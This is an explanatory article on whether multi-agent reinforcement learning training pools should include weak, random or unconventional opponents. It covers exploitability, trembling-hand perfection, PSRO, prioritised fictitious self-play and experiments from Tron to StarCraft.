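# Weak and unconventional opponents in multi-agent training populations

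## Self-play, training pools and exploitability

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, programs that act and receive numerical rewards, learn in a shared environment. Researchers have used it to build strong players of Go, poker and StarCraft, and to build partners for people in cooperative tasks. Each agent needs others to practise with, usually copies of itself or a pool of other agents. The pool may contain only competent players, or it may also include agents that play badly, play at random or follow strategies that strong players have abandoned. Adding such agents might make the trained agent harder to exploit or better at working with people, but it might also waste training time on games from which it learns very little.

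An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. In current systems, the rule is usually a neural network that assigns a probability to every available action, so a policy can be fully predictable, fully random or anything in between. Training adjusts the network so that the agent collects more reward. In self-play, the agent trains against current or past copies of itself. IBM researchers used this method in 1992 for the backgammon program TD-Gammon. Its main advantage is that the opponent improves at the same pace as the learner, so the two are always evenly matched.

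In self-play against only its latest copy, an agent can cycle through strategies without improving. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (October 2019), about its StarCraft II program, illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. An agent that favours rock gives way to one that favours paper, then scissors, then rock again, with each version beating the one before it. A common remedy is to save frozen copies of the agent, called checkpoints, in a pool from which the training process draws opponents. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) call this pool a policy population in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*.

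The simplest way to use a pool is fictitious self-play, which draws opponents evenly from all past versions of the learner. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that the learner then spends many games on much weaker opponents, which give it only a weak learning signal. Prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP) therefore sets the odds of meeting each opponent by the learner's win rate against it. Any pool of old checkpoints already contains some weak players, so the dispute is over how much of the training should be against them and whether designers should add more on purpose.

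### Zero-sum and common-payoff games

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a mistake by one player helps the other. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward, so a mistake by one player hurts them all. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) shows this difference with two small game trees. In both, an AI moves first, a human moves second, and the AI assumes that the human will play perfectly.

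In the zero-sum tree, the AI picks the branch where a perfect opponent would hold it to 3 points, and it gets 7 because the human errs. In the common-payoff tree, the AI picks the branch where a perfect partner would earn them both 8, but the human errs and both get 1, the worst result in the tree. Planning for a perfect human guarantees the AI at least 3 points in the zero-sum game but gives no such protection in the common-payoff game.

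### Exploitability

A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to someone who always plays rock is to always play paper. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy.

Equilibria have a special standing in two-player zero-sum games because of the minimax theorem, which Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out. Write $v(\pi,\pi')$ for the average score of a player who uses policy $\pi$ against an opponent who uses $\pi'$. Then

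$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} v(\pi,\pi') \;=\; \min_{\pi'}\max_{\pi} v(\pi,\pi') \;=\; v^*.$$

The number $v^*$ is the value of the game. The player can guarantee at least this much on average however well the opponent plays, and a good enough opponent can prevent the player from getting more. In a symmetric game such as rock-paper-scissors the value is 0. The exploitability of a policy is its shortfall from this value when it meets its best responder:

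$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi) \;=\; v^* - \min_{\pi'} v(\pi,\pi').$$

Many games give the two seats different roles, so researchers usually average over both. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, write $J$ for player 1's expected return and define

$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi_1,\pi_2) \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1',\pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} J(\pi_1,\pi_2')\Big].$$

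A pair of policies with zero exploitability is a Nash equilibrium. For games with more than two players, *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages the amount each player could gain by deviating alone. Some papers instead report the sum of these gains, called NashConv, which is twice the exploitability in two-player games.

Exploitability in rock-paper-scissors is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and a policy plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock and loses to scissors, and so averages $r-s$. Always playing scissors averages $p-r$, and always playing rock averages $s-p$. Mixing these moves cannot average more than the best of them, so the policy's exploitability is the largest of the three numbers.

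A policy that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability has an exploitability of 0, because every reply to it averages 0 per round. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, because paper wins every round. A policy that plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter each has an exploitability of ¼, because an opponent who always plays paper wins an average of ¼ per round.

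| Policy | Score against uniform play | Score against always-rock | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always-rock | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always-paper | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy plays each move with equal probability, so every strategy averages a score of zero against it. Tying with an equilibrium player is therefore no evidence of low exploitability. A player who always chooses rock also averages zero, even though anyone who notices the pattern can win every round. The equilibrium player can't take advantage of this weakness. Always playing paper does, but it is as exploitable as always playing rock.

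In poker, head-to-head results can also understate how exploitable an agent is. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, matched a near-equilibrium policy against an agent trained by reinforcement learning on Leduc poker, a miniature version of the game. The near-equilibrium policy won 0.72 chips per game. A best responder would have won about 2.39 against the same agent, more than three times as much. The trained agent was slightly more exploitable than a bot that acts at random.

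### Estimating exploitability from below

Computing an exact best response requires a calculation over every situation that can arise. According to Timbers and colleagues, this is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10^14 decision points, and infeasible for the no-limit game, which has about 10^160, or for Go. Rudolph and colleagues implemented exact calculations for five games of intermediate size, each with millions of situations that a player can tell apart.

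For larger games, researchers freeze the agent under test and train an attacker against it with ordinary reinforcement learning, treating the frozen agent as part of the environment. Whatever the attacker wins beyond the value of the game is a lower bound on exploitability, because a perfect best responder would win at least as much. A poor attacker therefore makes the agent look less exploitable than it is. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) reduces this error by training three attackers with different learning methods and reporting the highest exploitability found, which is still a lower bound.

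Estimating exploitability with a single attacker can produce a large error. Timbers and colleagues tested two attackers, a learned one and an older search method built on poker rules of thumb, against simple poker bots whose exploitability they could calculate. Against a bot that acts at random, the learned attacker found 99% of the true exploitability and the older method found 65%. Against a bot that always calls, the learned attacker found 69% and the older method found 99%.

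In chess, their attacker learned to beat a version of the AlphaZero program from early in its training but failed against later versions. The researchers suspect that it never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. The successful attack proves that the early version had a weakness, but the later versions may also have had weaknesses that this attacker, with this much training, did not find.

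In games like chess, exploitability can fail to distinguish strong programs from weak ones. A strong program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because a best responder beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest considering how much training an attacker needs as well as how much it wins.

### Weak, erratic, off-meta and exploiting opponents

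Proposals to "diversify" a pool can mean adding quite different kinds of opponent. A weak opponent loses to most competent players, as an early checkpoint or a poker bot that always folds would. An erratic opponent acts partly or wholly at random, like a bot that picks uniformly among the legal moves. Erratic opponents are usually weak too, but randomness and weakness are separate properties. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, uniform play is as random as a policy can be, yet no opponent can exploit it.

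In competitive games, the "meta" is the set of strategies that prevail among strong players at a given time. An off-meta opponent uses a strategy that is rare among those players, whether or not it is bad. DeepMind's January 2019 post *AlphaStar*, on an earlier version of the StarCraft program, gives an example. Early in training, many agents favoured very fast attacks with Photon Cannons or Dark Templars, but later agents dropped these as too risky. An agent that still used them would then have been off-meta, and possibly dangerous to an opponent that had forgotten how to defend against them.

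An exploiter is an agent trained to beat another agent or a pool. AlphaStar's league training pits main agents against exploiters and frozen past agents, and some of its exploiters played only against the current main agents. An exploiter need not be good at the game in general. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained attackers that lose to human amateurs but won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. KataGo was then the strongest publicly available Go program.

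Such an attacker would count as a weak opponent if judged by its results against everyone but KataGo. It differs from other weak opponents because training selected it to exploit one victim's blind spot, which an early checkpoint or a bot that folds every hand would do only by luck.

### Three measures of success

"Robust" can mean that a best responder cannot beat the agent, that the agent beats weak or unusual opponents, or that it works well with unfamiliar partners. Exploitability measures the first, and the agent's scores with those opponents and partners measure the other two. A training method can improve one of these measures while leaving another unchanged or making it worse.

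Much of the literature reports scores without measuring exploitability. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compares training a card-game agent against the current policy, against checkpoints and against a fixed bot. Training against the current policy gives the highest win rate against three simple bots. Win rates against these bots don't measure how any of the agents would perform against a trained attacker.

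*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes an agent that ranked above 99.8% of human players on the official server. The games were anonymous, so opponents had no chance to study the agent, and Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues caution that the ranking does not directly measure how easily opponents could exploit it under repeated play. Ding makes the same complaint about the field as a whole.

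An agent's scores can also rise against one set of opponents and fall against another. *Alpha-Kitten* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) found that more training games against fixed outside opponents improved a card-playing agent's results against outsiders but worsened them against other trained agents.

Exploitability has no direct counterpart in common-payoff games, because a partner who shares the agent's reward has no reason to reduce it. The danger in these games is that agents learn private conventions. Carroll and colleagues cite agents for the cooperative card game Hanabi that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. Two copies of such an agent share this convention, but a human partner would not know what the hint meant.

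*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) states the usual finding that self-play does not produce agents that generalise well to new partners. Researchers test for this with cross-play, which pairs agents with partners from separate training runs. The aim is zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with a partner never met in training. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) distinguishes it from ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent may learn about its partner as they play.

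Cross-play can overestimate how well agents coordinate with new partners, because separate training runs can settle on the same convention by chance. In one experiment in *PopGen* (2026), pairs of agents had to meet at one of four landmarks, and four independently trained policies all chose the same one. These policies would do well in cross-play but could still fail with a partner that went to a different landmark.

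### Four positions on the training pool

Supporters of a broad pool hold that weak, erratic and unconventional agents show the learner situations that strong opponents never create and teach it to exploit mistakes. For example, *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a poker agent partly against hand-written weak policies and old checkpoints. DeepMind, by contrast, argued in its work on AlphaStar that the most useful training partners are exploiters, which look for the main agent's flaws and need not beat anyone else. Rudolph and colleagues doubt that competitive agents need a pool at all. In their tests, well-tuned self-play with entropy regularisation, a training bonus that keeps a policy from becoming deterministic, did at least as well on exploitability as more elaborate methods. Carroll and colleagues treat cooperation as a separate problem, because a cooperative agent suffers from its partners'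 mistakes too and so has to learn how they actually behave, mistakes included.

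## The case for including weak and erratic opponents

Strong players avoid moves that lose to a good reply, so an agent that trains only against strong players rarely sees those moves and gets little practice at answering them. If it answers them poorly, it may lose to an opponent that most competent players can beat, as KataGo did to the Go attackers. Weak and erratic opponents still make these moves, so training against them gives the agent practice at answering them.

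The case for including weak opponents predates deep reinforcement learning. Epstein found in *Toward an Ideal Trainer* (1994) that repeatedly training a game-playing program on the same high-quality lines of play prepared it too narrowly, and recommended practice against opponents of many skill levels. Epstein also found that random choice was an unreliable way to add variety, which favours opponents of mixed ability over ones that move at random.

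*MARSHAL* (2025) compared language models trained on simple games by self-play with models trained against fixed expert opponents. The models trained against experts did much worse on games outside their training. This supports the complaint about narrow expert play, but the better-performing models trained by self-play, with no weak opponents added on purpose, and the test changed both the game and the opponent.

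### A move that strong players avoid

A very small game shows how the practice disappears. The opponent moves first and chooses "normal" or "odd". After "normal", the game ends and both players score 0. After "odd", the learner answers with L, which wins 1, or R, which loses 1. The opponent's score is the negative of the learner's. The value of the game is 0, because a learner who always answers L never loses, and neither does an opponent who always plays "normal".

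Suppose the learner answers "odd" with R with probability $q$. Playing "odd" then earns the opponent $q-(1-q)=2q-1$ per game on average, while "normal" earns 0. A best responder takes whichever is higher, so the learner's exploitability is

$$\mathrm{expl}(q)=\max(0,\;2q-1).$$

Early in self-play, the opponent tries both moves, and the learner finds that L is the better answer to "odd". Once the learner answers correctly more than half the time, "odd" loses points for the opponent, so the opponent stops playing it. After that, no training game requires a choice between L and R, so no reward corrects it. A neural network uses the same weights in many situations, so later training on other positions can change the learner's answer to "odd". In a larger game, there may be many odd moves that the learner has never had to answer.

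If the untrained learner plays R 80% of the time, an attacker who always plays "odd" gains 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per game on average. The learner's results against its usual opponents don't reveal this weakness, because those opponents never play "odd".

Suppose that a uniformly random opponent replaces the usual one in 20% of games. It plays "odd" half the time, so the learner faces the choice between L and R against it in 10% of all games. L earns more than R in every one of them, so training pushes $q$ towards 0. In this game, adding the random opponent therefore makes the learner impossible to exploit and lets it win a point whenever a weak opponent plays "odd", without lowering its score against strong opponents.

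Self-play can correct the mistake by itself if the players keep exploring. If the usual opponent still tried "odd" now and then, it would return to the move once it began to work. This is one reason supporters of self-play use entropy regularisation. The case for adding opponents is stronger when an odd move works only if the right moves follow it, because an isolated try would then usually lose and the usual opponent would have no reason to repeat it.

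Random opponents are poor at following one move with another that builds on it. With five moves to choose from, a random player makes a particular sequence of three moves once in 125 attempts and a particular sequence of ten about once in 10 million. If random players appear in 20% of games, the ten-move sequence turns up about once in 49 million games. Random opponents can therefore prepare an agent for simple mistakes but will almost never show it a long, unusual plan.

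### Equilibria that survive mistakes

Game theorists met a similar problem in the definition of equilibrium. Suppose that the opponent in the small game always plays "normal" and the learner would answer "odd" with L or R with equal probability. These policies form a Nash equilibrium because the opponent would average 0 from either move, and the learner cannot gain by changing its answer to a move that the opponent never plays. The learner has zero exploitability, but it would fail half the time to punish an opponent who played "odd" by mistake.

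Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, excluded such equilibria by assuming that players sometimes make mistakes. Every player must choose every available move with at least some small probability, so play can reach every part of the game. A set of policies is trembling-hand perfect if equilibria of these altered games approach it as the probability of a mistake shrinks towards zero.

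In the small game, let the opponent slip into "odd" with probability $\varepsilon$. The learner's average score is

$$\varepsilon\,(1-2q),$$

which is highest at $q=0$ for any $\varepsilon$ above zero, however small. Answering L is therefore the only policy for the learner that survives.

Subgame perfection, an earlier and weaker concept of Selten's, also requires L here. It requires sensible play in every part of the game that forms a complete game of its own. In poker, a player who sees an unexpected bet still doesn't know the other player's cards, so the position does not form a separate game and subgame perfection may not restrict the reply. Trembling-hand perfection covers such cases too. Selten proved that every finite game in which players remember everything they have seen and done has at least one trembling-hand perfect equilibrium.

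This theory supports preparing for mistakes, but Selten's players go back to playing well after a mistake, whereas a random training opponent continues to play at random. Suppose the learner has a third answer to "odd", a gamble called G, after which the opponent moves again. The learner wins 4 if the opponent blunders and loses 1 if the opponent replies correctly.

Against an opponent who blunders half the time, G averages 1.5 points and L averages 1. If the learner meets "odd" only in games against random opponents, it will learn to play G. An attacker can then play "odd", reply correctly to G and win 1 point every game, more than the 0.6 available before the extra training. L is still the right reply to a competent player who has made one mistake. An opponent that plays well apart from occasional random moves would therefore be closer to Selten's idea than one that plays randomly throughout.

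Later versions of the theory make different assumptions about the two players. *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022) describes one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium, which assumes that a machine plays without error against an opponent who may make mistakes. Every two-player zero-sum game in which the players have perfect memory has such an equilibrium. A computer can find one in polynomial time by solving a series of linear programs, each allowing smaller mistakes than the last. But the calculation requires a complete description of the game, which is far too large to write out for Go or no-limit poker.

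### What a learner needs to see

Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, asked which recorded games a learner needs if it cannot play new ones. Earlier work had shown that records of the best policy are enough for an agent acting alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, records of equilibrium play are not enough. The records must also cover every situation that can arise when either player keeps to the equilibrium and the other does anything else.

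Their proof uses a game with two moves for each player. Player 1 chooses a row and wants a high payoff, while player 2 chooses a column and wants a low one. The records cover three of the four combinations:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Bottom | not recorded | 0.75 |

If the missing payoff is 0, the equilibrium is top and left. Player 1 would drop from 0.25 to 0 by switching to bottom, and player 2 would concede 0.5 by switching to right. If the missing payoff is 1, bottom is better for player 1 in both columns, so player 1 chooses it and player 2 does best with right. The same records fit both games, and the learner cannot distinguish the games by collecting more records of the same three combinations. In at least one of the two games, any algorithm will therefore return policies from which the players could gain a combined 0.25 or more by deviating.

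Records of strong play have the same gap in the odd-move game. They contain only "normal", so they don't show whether L or R wins after "odd".

Cui and Du also proved that full coverage of these one-sided deviations is sufficient, and gave an algorithm that finds an approximate equilibrium from such records. Their bound on the error is proportional to $\sqrt{C^*/n}$, where $n$ is the number of recorded games. $C^*$ is the largest ratio between how often a deviating player would reach a situation and how often the records contain it, so thinner coverage means a larger $C^*$. If $C^*$ is ten times larger, the same guarantee requires ten times as many games.

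In the odd-move game, an attacker can force the choice between L and R every time, but the choice comes up in only one in ten training games when 20% of opponents are random. That ratio is 10, and more games can easily make up the difference. For the ten-move sequence, the ratio would be about 49 million. A random opponent makes every move sometimes, so it satisfies the coverage condition in principle, but it can still give a learner too little practice in any realistic amount of training.

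The theorem gives supporters of a broad pool a precise reason to worry about unvisited situations. It gives less support for including weak opponents in particular, because the records must also include games in which the learner plays each of its possible policies against an equilibrium opponent. A pool of only poor players would generally lack those games.

Coverage also helps only if the learner uses it well. Cui and Du's algorithm computes an equilibrium from the records, using cautious estimates for both players, while ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the best response to whichever opponents appeared. Games against a random opponent would contain both the blunder and the correct reply to the gamble G. The equilibrium algorithm would then have the information to reject G, but ordinary reinforcement learning would still favour it. The theorem is also limited to fixed records.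 In self-play, agents generate new games as they learn and may cover the necessary deviations through exploration.

### Territory Paint Wars

*Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, April 2026) describes an agent that lost its ability to beat bad players at a simple computer game. Singh trained two agents, Pink and Green, on a board of 100 tiles. Each agent paints the tile it occupies and can either move or lock the tile so that the other cannot reclaim it. The agent with more tiles after 250 steps wins. The two sides start in equivalent positions, and random players win equally often from either side.

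Singh first corrected five faults in the training program, including badly scaled rewards. The corrected agent won 73.5% of its games against a uniformly random player after 8,000 training games, but only 21.6% after 12,000. Pink and Green each still won about half of their games against each other throughout this decline, so self-play results alone would not have revealed it.

Singh attributes this to competitive overfitting, in which each agent adapts so closely to the other's habits that it can no longer cope with anyone else. The remedy was to replace Green with a uniformly random player in 20% of Pink's training games. After 12,000 training games with this change, Pink won an average of 77.1% of its games against a random player across ten training runs. Individual runs ranged from 55.7% to 93.9%, with a standard deviation of 12.6 percentage points.

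These results support the use of random opponents less than they appear to, because the random player used in the test was also the one added to training. The experiment shows that practice against an opponent helps against that same opponent, but not whether it helps against a different weak player or an unusual strategy. Ananda Kumar's work on card-playing agents comes closer to testing this, since the agents' outside opponents included language models.

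The evidence for the collapse comes from a single training run. Singh reports a very small p-value for the difference between 21.6% and the ten later runs, but the calculation treats 21.6% as the exact result of training without random opponents. Other runs without them might have ended much higher or lower, just as the runs with random opponents differed by almost 40 points. The run with random opponents that used the same random seed reached 93.9%, but one matched pair is not enough to tell how often the collapse would occur.

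Random opponents also failed to prevent very poor results in two other runs. Singh kept them in 20% of games but removed one of the other corrections each time. Without a method for crediting early moves with later rewards, the agent won 9.6% of its games against the random player. Without rescaled inputs, it won 12.6%, despite winning 97–100% of its recent self-play games earlier in training. Both results are worse than the original collapse. Training against random players is evidently not enough if the learning method is faulty.

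The collapsed pair cannot be a Nash equilibrium, although Singh describes it as one. In a symmetric zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy at least breaks even on average against every opponent. Pink won only 21.6% of its games against a random player, and few games are ties. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the random player gained roughly 0.55 per game, which is a lower bound on Pink's exploitability. Green could have done much better against Pink by moving at random.

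Self-play had therefore missed a very easy improvement. The experiment doesn't settle whether it needed random opponents to expose the weakness or only a better learning method. A random player no longer profits from the agents that practised with random opponents, but a trained attacker still might. Singh didn't train one against them, so their exploitability is unknown.

Agents trained by self-play can still do well against weak opponents. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, training against the current policy gave a 90.1% win rate against a random player, compared with 88.7% for training against old checkpoints. Self-play provides weak opponents early on, when the learner is still weak. However, the difference in win rates is small, and the experiment used a limited training budget. Old checkpoints might be more useful in longer training, when the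 learner has more time to forget how to beat weak opponents.

### Tron players and the public

A much older experiment tested agents bred by self-play against thousands of unfamiliar opponents. In the game Tron, two players steer motorcycles that leave walls behind them, and a player who hits a wall loses. In September 1997, Pablo Funes and colleagues at Brandeis University put a version on the web in which the public played against small programs.

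The robots evolved in two stages. In the background, a large population played Tron against each other, and the system bred new robots from the winners. The best then joined a population of 100 that played against visitors to the site. After each round of games, the system removed the robots with the worst results against people and replaced them with new ones from the background.

In earlier experiments that used self-play alone, pairs of robots often settled into tight spirals that kept them as far apart as possible. Neither attacked, so neither learned how to deal with an attack. A human player had no reason to avoid attacking.

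At the start, the system as a whole played worse than 70% of its human opponents. It later rose into the top 5%, as Funes reports in *Evolution as Learning*, and eventually into the top 3%. Funes credits selection by people for the rise to expert level. An accidental interruption supports this. For tens of thousands of games, a flawed scoring formula failed to pick out the robots that were strongest against people, and the system stopped improving, even though self-play was supplying better newcomers. Funes's *New Fitness Measure for the Main Population*, which covers 366,018 games, reports that progress resumed when the researchers corrected the formula. The better newcomers also contributed to the later gains, so selection by people was not the only cause.

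The researchers also bred a separate population for 600 generations with no human involvement, then let people play against the best robot from each of ten generations. The table shows results for five of these robots, from Funes's *Test Against Humans*.

| Generation | Win rate against test robots | Share of rated robots that it outranked in play against people |
|---|---|---|
| 360 | 10.0% | 0.1% |
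| 387 | 46.7% | 80.6% |
| 416 | 75.6% | 40.7% |
| 410 | 78.9% | 80.3% |
| 535 | 96.7% | 77.2% |

All ten robots had been the best of their generation, yet their results against people varied widely. The robot from generation 387 lost more than half of its games against the test robots but ranked slightly higher against people than the robot that won almost all of its test games. The same robot was weakest in both tests, but among the other nine, success against robots barely predicted success against people.

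Funes, in *Human-Machine Coevolution*, concludes that breeding robots against each other was insufficient and that simulation cannot fully replace contact with the real opponents. This supports the claim that self-play can leave out situations that matter outside it, but it is weaker support for adding bad players, because the people who played the robots ranged from beginners to experts and the researchers did not separate their effects. The researchers also used games against people both to select the robots and to test them, so the robots improved against the kind of opponent they were selected to beat. The site chose a robot at random for each game, so it was hard for anyone to study one robot's weaknesses. The rankings therefore measure how well the robots did against a varied public, not how badly they would have lost to someone who could practise against the same robot repeatedly.

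## The case for exploiters over weak opponents

Supporters of exploiters argue that other weak opponents expose an agent's flaws only by luck. They also object to training against opponents that almost never win, and Vinyals and colleagues call such games wasted. Their alternative, AlphaStar's league, builds on fictitious play, a method for solving games that dates from around 1950.

### From fictitious play to policy-space response oracles

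George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951. In each round, each player counts how often the opponent has made each move and plays the best response to those frequencies. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose two players use Brown's method in rock-paper-scissors, both opening with rock and repeating their last move whenever two replies are equally good. They play paper for the next three rounds, scissors for six, rock for nine, and so on in ever longer runs. Their average strategy has an exploitability of 0.3 after 10 rounds, 0.16 after 31 and 0.027 after 976. But their next move is still completely predictable, and an opponent who knew it would win every time. Brown's method therefore makes only the average of all past moves hard to exploit, so a developer who trains by fictitious self-play and then deploys just the newest network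 does not get this guarantee.

Brown's players need a complete table of payoffs. Neural fictitious self-play, which Johannes Heinrich and David Silver introduced in 2016, replaces the table with two networks for each player. One learns a best response to the opponents by reinforcement learning, and the other approximates the average of all the player's past best responses by learning to imitate them. During training, the player mostly follows the average policy and sometimes the best response. The average policy is the one kept after training.

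Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), from a 2017 paper by Marc Lanctot and colleagues, keeps past policies as separate agents and chooses among them more carefully. The method starts with a few policies and a table of their scores against each other. It computes a Nash equilibrium of that table, which is a mixture of the existing policies, and trains a new policy as a best response to the mixture. It then adds the new policy to the pool, measures its scores against the others and repeats.

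If PSRO starts with a single policy that always plays rock, the first best response is to always play paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of the two-policy table is to choose paper every time, and the next best response is to always play scissors. With all three policies in the table, the equilibrium is to choose each one a third of the time. No reply can score more than 0 against that mixture, so the process ends after two best responses. In a large game, each best response is a long training run, and the process may need very many of them.

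Both methods add a new policy because it beats earlier ones, not simply because it is weak or unconventional. PSRO also stops using an old policy once the equilibrium gives it no weight, while Brown's average always leaves it some weight.

### How a weak opponent can do harm

In the odd-move game, training against random opponents could make an agent more exploitable. The same can happen in rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move, the "dud", which loses 2 points to rock, loses 1 point to paper or scissors, and ties with itself. No sensible player would choose it, so the value of the game is still 0, and playing the other three moves with equal probability still has an exploitability of 0.

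Suppose a learner trains against a pool in which 10% of opponents play the dud and the rest play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

| Learner's move | Score against dud | Score against uniform play | Average against the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Scissors | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Dud | 0 | −1.33 | −1.2 |

The best response to this pool is to always play rock. This gains about 0.07 points per round over uniform play, which averages 0.13, but it raises exploitability from 0 to 1, because an opponent who always plays paper wins every round. Reducing the share of duds does not help, because every sensible move scores the same against uniform opponents, so even one dud in a thousand games makes rock the best choice.

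The harm from duds depends on the learner's other opponents. The uniform players could be replaced with an exploiter that always plays the best response to the learner's current policy. If the learner then moves a small probability $e$ from paper to rock, it gains $e$ per round against duds but loses $e$ per round to the exploiter. With duds in 10% of games, the change gains $0.1e$ and loses $0.9e$, so the learner does better to stay uniform. Duds begin to distort its play only when they fill more than half of its games. This is a strong argument for exploiters, but it assumes that the exploiter reacts perfectly to every change in the learner.

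A similar problem arose when Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used PSRO to train teams in a football simulator, with the simulator's built-in bot in the starting pool (*An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios*). The bot sometimes fails to recognise offside, so the first team learned to send all its players into the opposing half, win free kicks when the bot strayed offside, and charge at the goal. Later teams kept this style whatever extra rewards the researchers offered.

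The sixteenth generation learned to defend but lost to the bot, and the seventeenth stopped defending and beat the bot again. Song and colleagues call the charging style easily exploitable, though they judged this from replays and did not train an attacker against it. They replaced the bot in the pool with the best teams from other training runs.

PSRO would have dropped a useless opponent, but it kept giving the built-in bot weight because the bot could beat teams that stopped charging. Each new team also started from the previous one's network, which made it harder to move away from the old style. The case is therefore evidence against using opponents with a large, fixed flaw more than against using weak opponents in general. Song and colleagues chose the replacement teams because they played in different ways, and those teams were not especially strong either.

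### Choosing among old selves

Most large projects have drawn opponents from the learner's own checkpoints instead of writing them by hand. How far back to sample depends on the game. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues trained simulated bodies to wrestle in a sumo ring, where an agent wins by knocking the other over or pushing it out. They compared four rules for drawing opponents from past versions, then matched the resulting agents against each other. The table shows each agent's average win rate against the other three.

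| Training opponents | Two-legged "Humanoid" | Four-legged "Ant" |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| Most recent fifth of versions | 40% | 36% |
| Most recent half | 63% | 36% |
| All versions | 35% | 50% |

Training against only the latest version gave the worst result for both bodies. Including the earliest versions helped the Ant but hurt the Humanoid. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an Ant moving at random in a small ring is still a reasonable opponent, while a Humanoid moving at random falls over within a few steps. If so, a weak opponent is useful as long as it puts up some resistance. The experiment measured only how the four agents performed against each other, and the pattern may not be general. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) compared the latest, the best and randomly chosen past opponents in another simulated sumo game, and none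 of the three methods won more than 51% of its games against either of the others.

OpenAI Five, a program that beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in April 2019, played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against past versions. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019) included the past versions to prevent what they call strategy collapse, in which an agent needs only a narrow set of tactics to beat its latest self and forgets how to handle anything else.

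The system gave each past version a quality score and chose higher-scoring versions as opponents more often. A version's score fell when the current agent beat it and stayed the same when the current agent lost. The system therefore gradually dropped versions that could no longer win and kept those that still could.

AlphaStar's prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP) makes the same adjustment directly from win rates. If $x_B$ is the learner's probability of beating opponent $B$, the learner meets $B$ with probability

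$$\frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_C f(x_C)},$$

where the sum covers every opponent $C$ in the pool. The usual weighting is $f(x)=(1-x)^p$. A larger $p$ concentrates the games more heavily on the hardest opponents. The alternative, $f(x)=x(1-x)$, favours opponents of about the learner's own strength.

Suppose that the pool holds three opponents, which the learner beats 50%, 90% and 99% of the time. With $p=2$, their weights are 0.25, 0.01 and 0.0001. With the alternative, they are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.0099. Dividing by the totals gives these shares of the training games:

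| Learner's win rate | Even sampling | $(1-x)^2$ | $x(1-x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 96% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 33% | 4% | 26% |
| 0.99 | 33% | 0.04% | 3% |

Sampling the three opponents evenly uses two-thirds of the games on the two that rarely win. The weakest plays only about one game in 2,600 under squared weighting, $(1-x)^2$, where $x$ is the learner's win rate against an opponent. An opponent that the learner beats 1% of the time gets almost the maximum weight under $(1-x)^2$ but very little under $x(1-x)$. AlphaStar uses $x(1-x)$ for struggling agents, because they would learn little from losing every game.

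Vinyals and colleagues give another reason for concentrating on hard opponents. An agent that maximises its average score over an even mixture of opponents can ignore a rare strategy that beats it, as long as it does well against the rest. Squared weighting makes that strategy more common in training until the agent learns to counter it.

PFSP gives a weak opponent more games if the learner starts losing to it more often. In Singh's paint game, Pink's win rate against a random player fell from 73.5% to 21.6%. If PFSP had chosen between the random player and an evenly matched opponent, squared weighting would have given the random player about 22% of Pink's games at first, close to the 20% that Singh later set by hand. After the drop, the share would have risen to about 71%. PFSP can adjust this way only if the system keeps measuring the win rate against opponents that the learner seldom meets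 in training. AlphaStar ran these measurements on separate computers.

### AlphaStar's league

PFSP can only choose among opponents that already exist, so if no past version tried a particular attack, no weighting will bring it into training. This is a serious problem in StarCraft because many strategies work only after thousands of correct actions. An agent that has mastered ground units, for example, will usually do worse when it first tries to build aircraft, so training does not reward it for continuing.

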